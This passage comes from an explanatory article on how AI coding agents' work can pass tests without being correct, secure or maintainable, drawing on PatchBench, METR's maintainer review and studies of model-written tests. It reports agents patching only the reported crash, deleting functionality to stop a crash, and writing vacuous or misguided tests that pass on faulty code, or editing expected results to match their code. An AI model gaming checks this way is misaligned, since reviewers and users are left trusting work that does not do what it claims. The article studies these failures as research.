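Surveys by companies that use static analysis also suggest little progress. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) found that models produced secure code 55% of the time, averaged over all tasks and models, and described this as a ceiling that newer models hadn't broken. Such an average can hide improvement by the best models. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026) gives a mean of 56%, but the leading model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%, while more than half of the models scored between 50% and 53%.

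An overall improvement can also hide specific weaknesses. In Santos de Moura and colleagues' study, nearly all models kept writing user input into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Path traversal, the flaw in `read_menu`, affected at least half of the relevant working code from each of the newest models except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. New problems also appeared. In one search task, older flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek had searched for the user's exact text, but the newest ones treated it as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, and an attacker can write one that takes an enormous amount of computing time. CWEval has only one or two tasks for several of these weaknesses, so the rates for each are rough.

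The programming language and its libraries sometimes mattered more than the model. In tasks that check the digital signature on a login token, 73% of working Go programs were insecure, compared with only 4% of working Python programs, because Python's library won't read a token unless the programmer states which signature method to accept. Python did worse than JavaScript in tasks that load data from YAML, a text format. The Python prompts imported an unsafe loader, which most models used, and 80% of the working programs were insecure. The JavaScript loader was safe by default, and none of the working JavaScript programs were insecure. Teams can thus prevent some flaws by giving the model only safe functions to call, without testing for each flaw afterwards.

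### Stopping one exploit is not a repair

Security tests are finite too. If the restaurant learned that visitors could request `../payroll.txt`, a hurried developer might add this check to `read_menu`:

```python
if ".." in name:
    raise ValueError("not allowed")
```

The function would now pass both of the tests above. But if someone asks for a file by its full path, starting from the top of the disk, Python ignores the `menus` folder and opens that file, so a visitor who knows where the payroll is can still read it. The check also rejects a harmless menu called `soups..old.txt`. A better repair works out where the requested file really is:

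```python
def read_menu(name):
    folder = Path("menus").resolve()
    path = (folder / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(folder):
        raise ValueError("outside the menus folder")
    return path.read_text()
```

A reviewer can see that this version refuses any path that leads outside the folder, no matter how the visitor writes it. It could still fail if an attacker could swap files between the check and the read. The security test can't distinguish this repair from the hurried one.

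Agents that repair known vulnerabilities face the same kind of test. SEC-bench has 300 tasks based on real flaws in C and C++ projects. Each comes with a *proof of concept*, an input that demonstrates the flaw, usually by crashing the program. The graders accept a patch if that input no longer causes the crash. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks.

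One of those tasks involved mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list, but it sometimes didn't because of a wrong number in its code. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program then treated an ordinary value as a list and read memory it shouldn't have.

The developers corrected the number. The agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the value was a list. That stopped the reported crash, but similar code elsewhere had no such check and could still read the wrong memory. If the first argument was itself a list, it passed the new check, and the program silently used its contents as the whole set of arguments.

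Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, published in September, to catch such repairs. In each of its 213 tasks, drawn from 32 projects, the root cause is outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent can't find the right place for the repair just by following the report. About a quarter of agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled the published fixes, so the researchers also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and altered the surrounding code.

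They judged each patch in three stages:

1. They ran the original proof of concept.
2. They used *fuzzing*, which generates large numbers of varied inputs, to find other inputs that trigger the same flaw, and checked that none of them still caused an error. One of their two fuzzing methods found a median of 33 new variants per flaw.
3. They checked that the patched program still behaved correctly. It had to give the same output as a carefully checked reference repair on harmless inputs, without new memory errors, and pass the project's tests.

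| System | Stops the original exploit | Also stops its variants | Also behaves correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Average of all 11 systems | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Each row describes the same patches, so the deliberate difficulty of PatchBench's tasks doesn't explain the drop. For the three leading systems, about four in ten patches that stopped the demonstrated exploit failed the fuller checks. Results on the single exploit were also a poor way to compare systems. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped 96.2% of the original exploits but solved only 42.3% of the tasks, while the same agent with Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped 77.9% and solved 44.1%.

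Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original exploit but failed a later stage, and 41 of them just added an incomplete check near the crash. Other failures resembled those of the early program-repair tools. For example, in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, one agent stopped a crash by deleting all the code that extracted a certain kind of information. Raising the spending limit for each task from $5 to $25 increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

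The comparison with a reference repair could have rejected good patches that merely behaved differently, so Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that failed only because their output differed from the reference. None had fixed the vulnerability. The fuller checks still accepted some bad repairs. The researchers reviewed patches that had passed every stage and found that about 7% of those from Codex left part of the root cause in place.

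A team repairing a newly discovered flaw has no reference repair to compare its patch with. It can still generate variants of the exploit and compare the program's output on harmless inputs before and after the patch. But a correct repair may change some of that output, as it did in mruby, so someone who understands the program must decide which differences are correct.

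## Passing changes that maintainers would not merge

A patch can be correct and secure and still make a project harder to work on. *Maintainability* is how easily people can understand and change code later. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition from the ISO 25010 standard, which covers how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product to improve, correct or adapt it.

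### Two versions that pass the same tests

Suppose the restaurant adds a fee of 50 cents for paying by card, and two models each write a function for the final amount.

```python
def amount_due(total, people, card):
    """Return the amount due in whole cents: the bill, plus 10% service
    (rounded down) for six or more people, plus 50 for paying by card."""
    service = total // 10 if people >= 6 else 0
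    card_fee = 50 if card else 0
    return total + service + card_fee
```

```python
def amount_due(total, people, card):
    if card:
        if people >= 6:
            return total + total // 10 + 50
        return total + 50
    if people >= 6:
        return total + total // 10
    return total
```

Both versions return the same amount for every bill, so any test of the result will either pass on both or fail on both.

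If the restaurant raises the service charge to 12%, a programmer changes one line in the first version. The second version has the rate in two places, and if the programmer misses one, card and cash customers will pay different rates. A delivery fee would add one line and one term to the first version but double the cases in the second from four to eight. The extra work and risk depend on changes that nobody has asked for yet, so a test of what the function does today can't measure them.

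### What maintainers accepted

Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, do try to judge such drawbacks. In a study published in March, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 tasks, and 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged. The AI patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

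The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave a main reason. In the main analysis, they saw only AI patches that had passed the SWE-bench tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. This could have excluded correct patches that failed a bad test, but when the maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. Correcting for this hardly changed the results.

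The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR treated this as the rate to expect for good patches and divided each model's merge rate by it. In METR's example, a model whose patches are accepted for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%, because 34 is half of 68. The automated scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

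After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Both figures are shares of all tasks, including those where the agent's patch failed the tests. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't resolve the issue. The latter are plausible but wrong patches of the kind discussed earlier. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected many of the additional passing patches for code quality, so its merge rate was barely higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on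 code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models in this area.

### How noisy the decisions were

The 68% acceptance rate shows that approval depends partly on the reviewer and the occasion. Disagreements were often about final details, and on average maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore repeated the analysis, counting a passing patch as a success if maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The models' adjusted scores were still about half of their automated scores.

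The adjustment is uncertain. With 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The model in METR's example would have an adjusted score of 63% if the human rate were 54%, and 43% if it were 80%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. If so, the measured human rate is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low.

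The gap also varied by project: 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so their larger gaps could reflect either the project's standards or the individual reviewer's strictness.

### Limits of the comparison

The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without *continuous integration*, the automated tests and style checks that normally run on each pull request, because the patches were for old versions of the projects. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the patches easier to accept.

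Newer models might do better, and the study provides only weak evidence of how fast the gap is changing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but this difference was statistically significant only at the 10% level. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller study from the previous August. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the human developers' hidden tests. METR staff, rather than the maintainers, reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as it was.

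Only four of those 15 patches passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke rules on formatting or types, and two had other quality problems. One had a fault in its core function. The reviewers estimated that these patches would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers needed for a typical task. METR calls these estimates very rough.

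The two studies' results differ less than they appear to. If none of four passing patches is mergeable, the exact 95% upper bound on the mergeable share is 53%, which is compatible with the result from March. The smaller study also used larger tasks, with human patches that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, and a long patch has more places for a reviewer to find something wrong.

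### When people extend AI-assisted code

Maintainers who reject code are predicting that it will cause trouble. Borg and colleagues tested for such trouble more directly by having people extend code that others had written with or without AI. They preregistered the design. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

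The median time for the second task was 136 minutes with AI-assisted code and 173 minutes with code written without AI. Only 75 people completed this phase, so the difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The quality of the final code didn't differ significantly either. The experiment found no sign that AI assistance made the code harder to extend, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

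It also provides little evidence about code that nobody reads. The participants used assistants available in late 2024, mostly GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. A developer who steers an assistant and corrects its output has already done some of a reviewer's work.

### When agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 programming problems that grow in stages. In one, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for other languages, more complex patterns and automatic fixes. In every problem, the agent starts each stage with only the new specification and its own earlier code. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the 196 stages.

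The researchers also measured *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity found in functions with more than 10 independent paths. It rose in 77% of runs. In one run, a function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages because the agent kept adding branches for new options, much like the second version of `amount_due`. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human projects. These averages aren't directly comparable because a stage that adds a whole feature to a new program can change much more than a commit to a mature one.

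The agents also passed fewer of the basic tests in later stages, but those stages may have been harder. To tell whether building on AI-written code caused the drop, a study has to start the same task from both human-written and AI-written code.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did this by deleting the bodies of functions from benchmark projects and having an agent rewrite them. They kept a rewritten version if it passed the tests of existing behaviour but didn't solve the benchmark's issue. The same agent then attempted the issue twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human one.

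Across 16 comparisons, covering four models on four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12, equally well in one and better in three. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The largest gain, 6.2 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, amounts to a single task in a set of 16. The selection may have biased the results against the agents, because it removed the cases in which an agent's rewritten code had already fixed the issue.

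Some of this effect may come from behavioural differences that the tests missed. For instance, an agent's version might return an empty value where the human code raised an error. The odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high when the rewritten code checked inputs or handled errors differently. A stricter test suite could catch some of these differences, so they aren't purely a matter of maintainability.

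### A null result for code that passes

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, asked whether badly organised code or faults left by earlier tasks make later maintenance harder. They built 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, starting once from the developers' earlier patches and once from their own. Five coding systems, each running two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

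The table gives the agents' success on their own code minus their success on the developers' code, in percentage points.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |

The disadvantage was concentrated in code that already failed earlier hidden tests. In one project, an agent split its input into lines incorrectly, then reused the faulty logic in the next task. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent hadn't produced a valid change for the previous task, so the next task started with a feature missing. The −21.9 figure is large partly by definition, because an agent that inherits a failing test has to fix the failure to succeed, even though it wasn't asked to.

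When the inherited code passed every earlier test, neither difference was statistically significant. On the new task alone, the 95% interval ran from −4.0 to +1.1 points, so a small disadvantage remains possible. This is good evidence for relying on tests, at least when agents do the later work. But the tests were hidden from the agents, and two thirds of the starting points failed them, so a team with weaker tests would have accepted much of the faulty code. The changes were also small (the developers' median patch was 17 lines), and three changes may be too few for the effects of poor design to build up.

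Patel and colleagues found a disadvantage even though their rewritten code had also passed the existing tests. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Patel and colleagues always had the agent rewrite the functions involved in the next issue, so any oddity in the new code was more likely to matter. Neither study had people extend the agents' code, so they can't show how much harder or easier extending it would be for a human maintainer.

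### How much of the judgement can be automated

A team can address some of maintainers' objections without human review. Formatting tools and type checkers can find the kind of rule-breaking METR saw in three of the four passing patches in its smaller study, and an agent can run them before submitting a patch. The team can also block functions above a certain complexity, or tell the agent to avoid verbose code.

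Such limits can improve the measurements without making the code easier to change. Both versions of `amount_due` are well below the usual limit of 10 paths. In Patel and colleagues' analysis, the complexity of the inherited code didn't predict which version the agent would fail on. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid common forms of bad code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Borg and colleagues scored code from 1 to 10 with CodeHealth, a measure developed by Borg's employer, CodeScene. The second-highest score in the first phase went to an AI-assisted solution that added 10,788 lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. About 90% of the extra lines were comments, tests and a large library, but somebody would still have to maintain them.

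Automated follow-up tasks are more promising because they directly measure how hard later changes are. Before merging a patch, a team could have agents attempt several likely next changes on it and compare the results with those for an alternative patch. For `amount_due`, obvious choices would be raising the service charge and adding a delivery fee.

Somebody still has to choose those changes, which is easy for researchers only because they work from a project's history. Pan and colleagues found that, among code that passed all earlier tests, an agent's earlier work helped most when it had changed the functions the next task would need. They could measure this only by looking at the developers' next patch, which a team deciding whether to merge doesn't have yet.

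A language model could also review the code, but METR's earlier study left open how well models would judge such subjective questions. In the same study, METR said human standards for documentation and code quality might matter less if agents do most of the maintenance, but thought this somewhat unlikely because those standards are useful in any large project.

Other decisions depend on what the project is for. A maintainer has to decide whether to support a new option for years, and whether a more general design is worth its extra code. For example, the second version of `amount_due` is good enough unless the restaurant's owner plans to add more charges.

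## Tests written by the model that wrote the code

In most of the studies so far, the tests came from people or from a different system than the one that wrote the code. In everyday use, a coding agent often writes both, delivering a patch with new tests that it passes. This violates the assumption, in the argument for skipping review, that the tests were written independently of the code.

### A misreading that reaches both

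Suppose the restaurant wants to reward large orders, and a model writes this function and its tests:

```python
def discount(total):
    """Return the discount in whole cents, rounded down:
    10% of the part of the bill above 5,000 cents."""
    if total > 5000:
        return total // 10
    return 0

assert discount(8000) == 800
assert discount(3000) == 0
```

A bill of 8,000 cents is 3,000 cents over the limit, so the discount should be 300 cents. The model's code instead takes 10% of the whole bill once it passes 5,000 cents, and the expected result in its test is based on the same misreading of the docstring. A person writing tests from the docstring would probably have expected 300 and exposed the mistake.

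Suppose that 200 of 1,000 generated programs are wrong and that the tests accept every correct one. Independent tests that catch 80% of the wrong programs let 40 through, so 40 of the 840 accepted programs, or 4.8%, are wrong. Now suppose that 100 of the wrong programs come from the model misreading the task, and that its tests repeat the same mistake. All 100 pass. If the tests catch 80% of the other 100, 20 of those pass too, and 120 of the 920 accepted programs, or 13%, are wrong.

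More tests based on the same misreading wouldn't catch the 100 programs. Even if they caught every other wrong program, those 100 would make up 11% of the programs accepted. A model's own tests can still catch many of its slips, though. If it types a minus sign instead of a plus in the code, there is no particular reason to expect the matching mistake in a test.

### Misguided, vacuous and over-strict tests

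The test that expects a discount of 800 cents is misguided: it passes on the wrong function and would fail on the right one. A model's tests can also go wrong in other ways, as these two do:

```python
def test_large_order():
    print("Discount:", discount(8000))

def test_negative_bill():
    try:
        discount(-100)
    except ValueError:
        return
    assert False, "expected an error"
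```

`test_large_order` is a *vacuous test*. It prints the result of `discount` without checking it, so it would still pass if the function body were an empty stub. `test_negative_bill` is over-strict. It requires an error for a negative bill, although the docstring doesn't, so a correct function that returned 0 would fail. Correct functions would also fail a test whose expected answer was miscalculated, such as one that required a discount of 300 cents on a bill of 7,990 when the right answer is 299.

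An over-strict test produces a failure that somebody can investigate, although an agent told to make all the tests pass may change correct code to satisfy it. Misguided and vacuous tests pass, so nobody has a reason to look at them. A misguided test also does harm later, because it fails when someone corrects the function.

### Tests generated from faulty code

A model can also pick up a mistake by reading the code it is testing. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens. As in their study of coverage, 11 models wrote tests for the faulty and fixed versions of 318 Java methods. Two models did this both with and without reasoning, giving 13 sets of results. The researchers then ran every test on both versions to see which tests were misguided and which could find the bug.

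When the models saw the faulty code, an average of 3.84% of their tests were misguided and 2.98% could find the bug. When they saw the fixed code, 0.46% were misguided and 8.51% could find the bug. The percentages are small because most tests never reach the bug, or reach it without their results changing. Among the tests whose results differed between the two versions, about 57% passed only on the faulty version when the model had seen the faulty code, compared with about 5% when it had seen the fixed code.

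When given faulty code, reasoning models wrote a larger share of misguided tests than other models did, averaging 4.61% compared with 2.94%. The share was also higher with reasoning switched on for both models that ran in two modes, rising from 3.55% to 4.14% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 3.22% to 3.92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that is better at working out what code does is also better at this when the code is faulty, and then treats the faulty behaviour as intended. In support, they found that models with a larger share of misguided tests from faulty code tended to have a larger share of bug-finding tests from fixed code (a correlation of 0.72).

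The researchers then tried to hide the bug from the model. They had the model describe what the method was meant to do, then gave it that description instead of the code when it wrote the tests. In a stronger version, the model looked for logical mistakes and missing safety checks before writing the description. The table gives averages over the 13 sets of results.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Misguided tests | Tests that could find the bug |
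|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Faulty code and a description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Neither, only the surrounding code | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Description only, written after a search for mistakes | 1.91% | 4.98% |
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Adding a description made little difference while the model could still see the faulty code. Asking the model to look for mistakes and then write tests with the code in view didn't help much either (3.85% and 3.06%). The model needed the code hidden and something else to work from. With neither code nor description, it wrote few misguided tests, but it was mostly guessing, and many of its tests failed on both versions.

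One of the methods produced the pop-up text for part of an image on a web page, but failed to escape characters that a browser might treat as code. In the ordinary description, the model wrote that the text "should be properly escaped", which left the escaping to the method's caller. That description led to three misguided tests and none that found the bug. When the model looked for mistakes first, it wrote that the method itself makes the text safe, and five of the resulting tests found the bug.

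As this example shows, a description can preserve the bug. The researchers inspected all 318 descriptions that each of two models wrote after the search for mistakes, and found that 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 21% of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's did so. Half of Gemini's 48 bug-preserving descriptions led to at least one misguided test, compared with 7% of its other 270. Even this stronger approach found the bug in an average of only 87 of the 318 methods, though that was nearly double the 45 found by tests written from the code.

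### Misguided tests in a project's later history

Test generators that keep only passing tests make the problem worse, because they discard any test that reveals an existing fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) examines what happens when a team merges the remaining tests.

The researchers inserted small faults into 145 real pull requests from three Python projects, SciPy (scientific computing), pandas (data analysis) and Qiskit (quantum computing). They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model that could see the correct code wrote a test that caught it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then saw the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, and wrote a test for the changed lines. It had up to six turns to make the test pass. The researchers included tests that never passed in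 their count.

They then carried each fault and its misguided test into the later versions of the project and checked whether the test still passed only on the faulty code.

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tests that were misguided | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Generated tests that revealed the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Misguided tests that still matched the fault at the end | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |
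| Misguided tests whose fault a developer's test later caught | 36.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% |

In SciPy, for example, one inserted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so that a call with the default settings raised an error. The generated test passed only if the call raised that error. A developer who later repaired the check would see the test fail, and would have to find out whether the repair or the test was wrong.

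The misguided tests persisted partly because of the study's design. The researchers put each fault back into every later version, so nobody had a chance to fix it, and a test that matches a fault will usually go on matching it until someone rewrites the code nearby. Such rewrites explain nearly all the misguided tests that dropped out. The developers' own tests rarely caught the faults in Qiskit and pandas, which is more worrying because it means a team can't count on its older tests to fail where the misguided ones pass. Users might have noticed some of these faults, but the study couldn't measure that.

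The faults were also artificial, and some were unrealistically obvious. Charoosaei and colleagues used only one fairly small model. A stronger one might recognise more faults, but it might also be better at following the instruction to produce a passing test, which would hide them.

### Suites that reject correct programs

A model that doesn't see the code can't copy its mistakes, but it has to work out every expected result from the request, and it can do this badly. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models wrote test suites for HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems from the docstring alone, and the researchers ran each suite on programs they already knew to be right or wrong. Depending on the model, the suites accepted between 5% and 44% of the correct programs. On HumanEval+, suites from the best open model, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 42% of the correct programs, compared with 44% for Claude Opus 4.8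 and 36% for GPT-5.1, two large commercial models run without reasoning.

Most of the suites ran without crashing. Of 164 written by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 15 crashed, but another 115 ran and contained an assertion that the reference solution failed. The model had usually chosen a reasonable input and then calculated the wrong answer for it. Replacing each wrong answer with the one the reference solution returned raised the share of usable suites from this model from 21% to 69%, and these suites still rejected about 95% of wrong programs, so most of the value of the model's tests lay in the inputs. The suites that still failed after this repair all required an error that the docstring didn't mention, as `test_negative_bill` does.

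Reasoning had mixed effects on a sample of 80 problems. Opus's test suites accepted 49% of correct programs without reasoning and 79% with it. For GPT-5.1, the share fell from 39% to 32% with reasoning, though this drop could be due to chance.

The precaution described earlier, discarding every suite that rejects a known-correct program, leaves only 5–39% of the HumanEval+ suites, depending on the model. It also doesn't remove suites that accept every program. For Mistral 7B, the weakest model, a quarter of the remaining suites accepted every wrong program, so a team should also try each suite on a known-incorrect program.

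The surviving Qwen suites also wrongly rejected more programs from other model families, with a false-reject rate of 6.4%, compared with 1.0% for programs written by Qwen models. Some tests apparently depended on incidental habits that Qwen models share.

These remedies need a correct program, which a team doesn't have when it asks for new code. If the team filled in the expected results by running the new code, every test would pass even if the code was wrong. In that case, the over-strict tests would have become misguided ones.

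### How agents use the tests they write

All the tests above were meant to be kept. A coding agent also writes temporary tests while it works, and these may serve another purpose. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. In the first 3,000, six models each attempted all 500 tasks with the same simple agent software. Its instructions recommended testing unusual cases but left the model to decide how.

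| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved nearly as many tasks as the best model. It may still have run the project's existing tests or typed quick checks into the command line, neither of which the researchers counted.

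The test files from the other five models contained about 44,000 statements that printed a value and only about 8,800 assertions. Chen and colleagues didn't test why, but the content of the prints suggests that the agents used them to find out what the code did. Depending on the model, 70% to 78% of the prints showed a function's result, an intermediate value or part of an object, which is what a programmer prints to understand unfamiliar code. An agent needs to know the right answer in advance to write an assertion, but it can read printed output and decide what to edit next without knowing it.

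A file that only prints values is useful to the agent, but for a reviewer it is as vacuous as `test_large_order`. The agent may have judged the printed values correctly, but the file doesn't record that judgement and will still "pass" if a later change makes the values wrong.

In the other 2,000 runs, the researchers changed the instructions, telling GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file and Kimi and DeepSeek to write none.

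| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, so forcing agents to write tests had no clear benefit, and forbidding tests saved a lot of computing with Kimi and DeepSeek. But the results don't prove that the tests were useless. When tests were forbidden, the 95% interval for the change in Kimi's share of tasks solved ran from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. A team might well pay for the extra tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which largely determine its cost) to avoid a loss of six points.

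GPT-5.2's total was unchanged, but it solved 27 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. With only one run per task under each set of instructions, ordinary variation between runs could account for these changes.

### Choosing programs by agreement

Imperfect tests can still help compare programs. CodeT, a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2022, has a model write many programs and many tests for the same request, then runs every program on every test. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. It then returns a program from the highest-scoring group.

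Suppose a model writes ten versions of `discount` and 20 tests. Six versions correctly apply the 10% to the part above 5,000 cents, and four apply it to the whole bill. Fourteen tests use small bills, for which both readings give the same answer. Of the six tests that use large bills, four check for the right answer and two check for the wrong one. The six correct versions pass 18 tests and score 6 × 18 = 108, while the four wrong ones pass 16 and score 4 × 16 = 64. CodeT therefore picks a correct version even though two of the tests are wrong.

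The method works when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Random mistakes tend to differ, so they produce small groups with low scores. But if the model misread this docstring six times out of ten, and its tests followed the same pattern, the wrong programs would score 108 and CodeT would choose one of them. Agreement therefore protects well against occasional errors but poorly against a misreading that the model usually makes.

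Recent systems use generated tests in a similar way to repair real projects. In *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), an agent first turns the issue into a detailed list of requirements. An agent then writes a patch and ten test scripts from that list. The system accepts the patch if it passes all ten. Otherwise, an agent looks for contradictions, omissions and ambiguities in the requirements and revises them, and the system tries again, up to four times in the main experiments. If no patch passes all ten scripts, the system uses the requirements that scored best.

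Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the scripts are wrong, but argue that the ten together still give a useful signal. On a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, REAgent with DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 46, compared with 35 for the best existing methods they tried. Averaged over samples from three benchmarks, REAgent solved 25.67% of tasks with one round and about 36% with ten. None of the other methods gained as much from extra rounds.

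This supports the use of imperfect tests during repair, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because each round also brings better requirements and another attempt. Much of REAgent's advantage on SWE-bench Verified also came from producing patches that could be applied to the project. It did so in 83% of tasks, compared with 61% for Trae-agent, one of the two methods that solved 35. Of the patches that could be applied, 55% of REAgent's and 57% of Trae-agent's solved the task.

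The patch and the tests also come from the same list of requirements. If the agent misunderstands the issue when it writes that list, a patch can pass all ten scripts and still do the wrong thing.

### A second model, or tests written first

There is indirect evidence that having a different model write the tests isn't enough, though none of these studies directly compares this with having one model write both the code and the tests. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people wrote the faulty Java code, and the models testing it still wrote more misguided tests than bug-finding ones.

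The same study measured the probability that three open models assigned to tests written by other companies' models. All three assigned misguided tests a probability roughly 10–17% higher per token when shown the faulty code than when shown the fix. A second model that reads the code before testing it is therefore likely to be biased by its faults in the same way as the first.

Writing the tests before the code prevents them from copying the code's mistakes. Charoosaei and colleagues cite a study by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis in which generating tests from faulty code reduced the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%. The order matters less than whether the model has access to the code, though. Tests written afterwards by a model given only the request are equally protected. If the agent later edits a test's expected result to match its code, writing the test first no longer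 helps.

Two authors can still misread the same sentence in the same way, even if the tests are written first or the code is hidden. The EvalPlus paper found that different models make some of the same mistakes. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that a second model writes the tests and shares the misreading half the time. Of the 100 programs that rest on the misreading, 50 pass automatically and 10 of the other 50 pass because the tests miss the error. So do 20 of the remaining wrong programs. Of the 880 accepted programs, 80 are wrong, or 9.1%. That is better than the 13% with fully shared misreadings, but still nearly twice the 4.8% with independent tests.

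To remove the rest of the error, the team needs information that doesn't depend on a model's reading of the request. The restaurant's owner could supply it by adding one example to the docstring: a bill of 8,000 cents gets a discount of 300. As *Judging Is Not Enumerating* points out, a single example is a much weaker check than a complete reference program, and it wouldn't reveal how the function should treat a refund. But it would expose this misreading in both the function and its tests.

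## The work of reviewing generated tests

The argument for skipping review depends on tests being less work to check than the code, but an agent that adds tests to its patch also gives the reviewer more to read.

### Four questions about one test

Suppose someone has corrected the misread `discount` function, so that a bill of 8,000 cents gets 300 cents off, and has added a test for that bill. The owner now wants to limit the discount to 1,000 cents. An agent submits a change that includes these edits to the tests, where a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

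```diff
 def test_discount():
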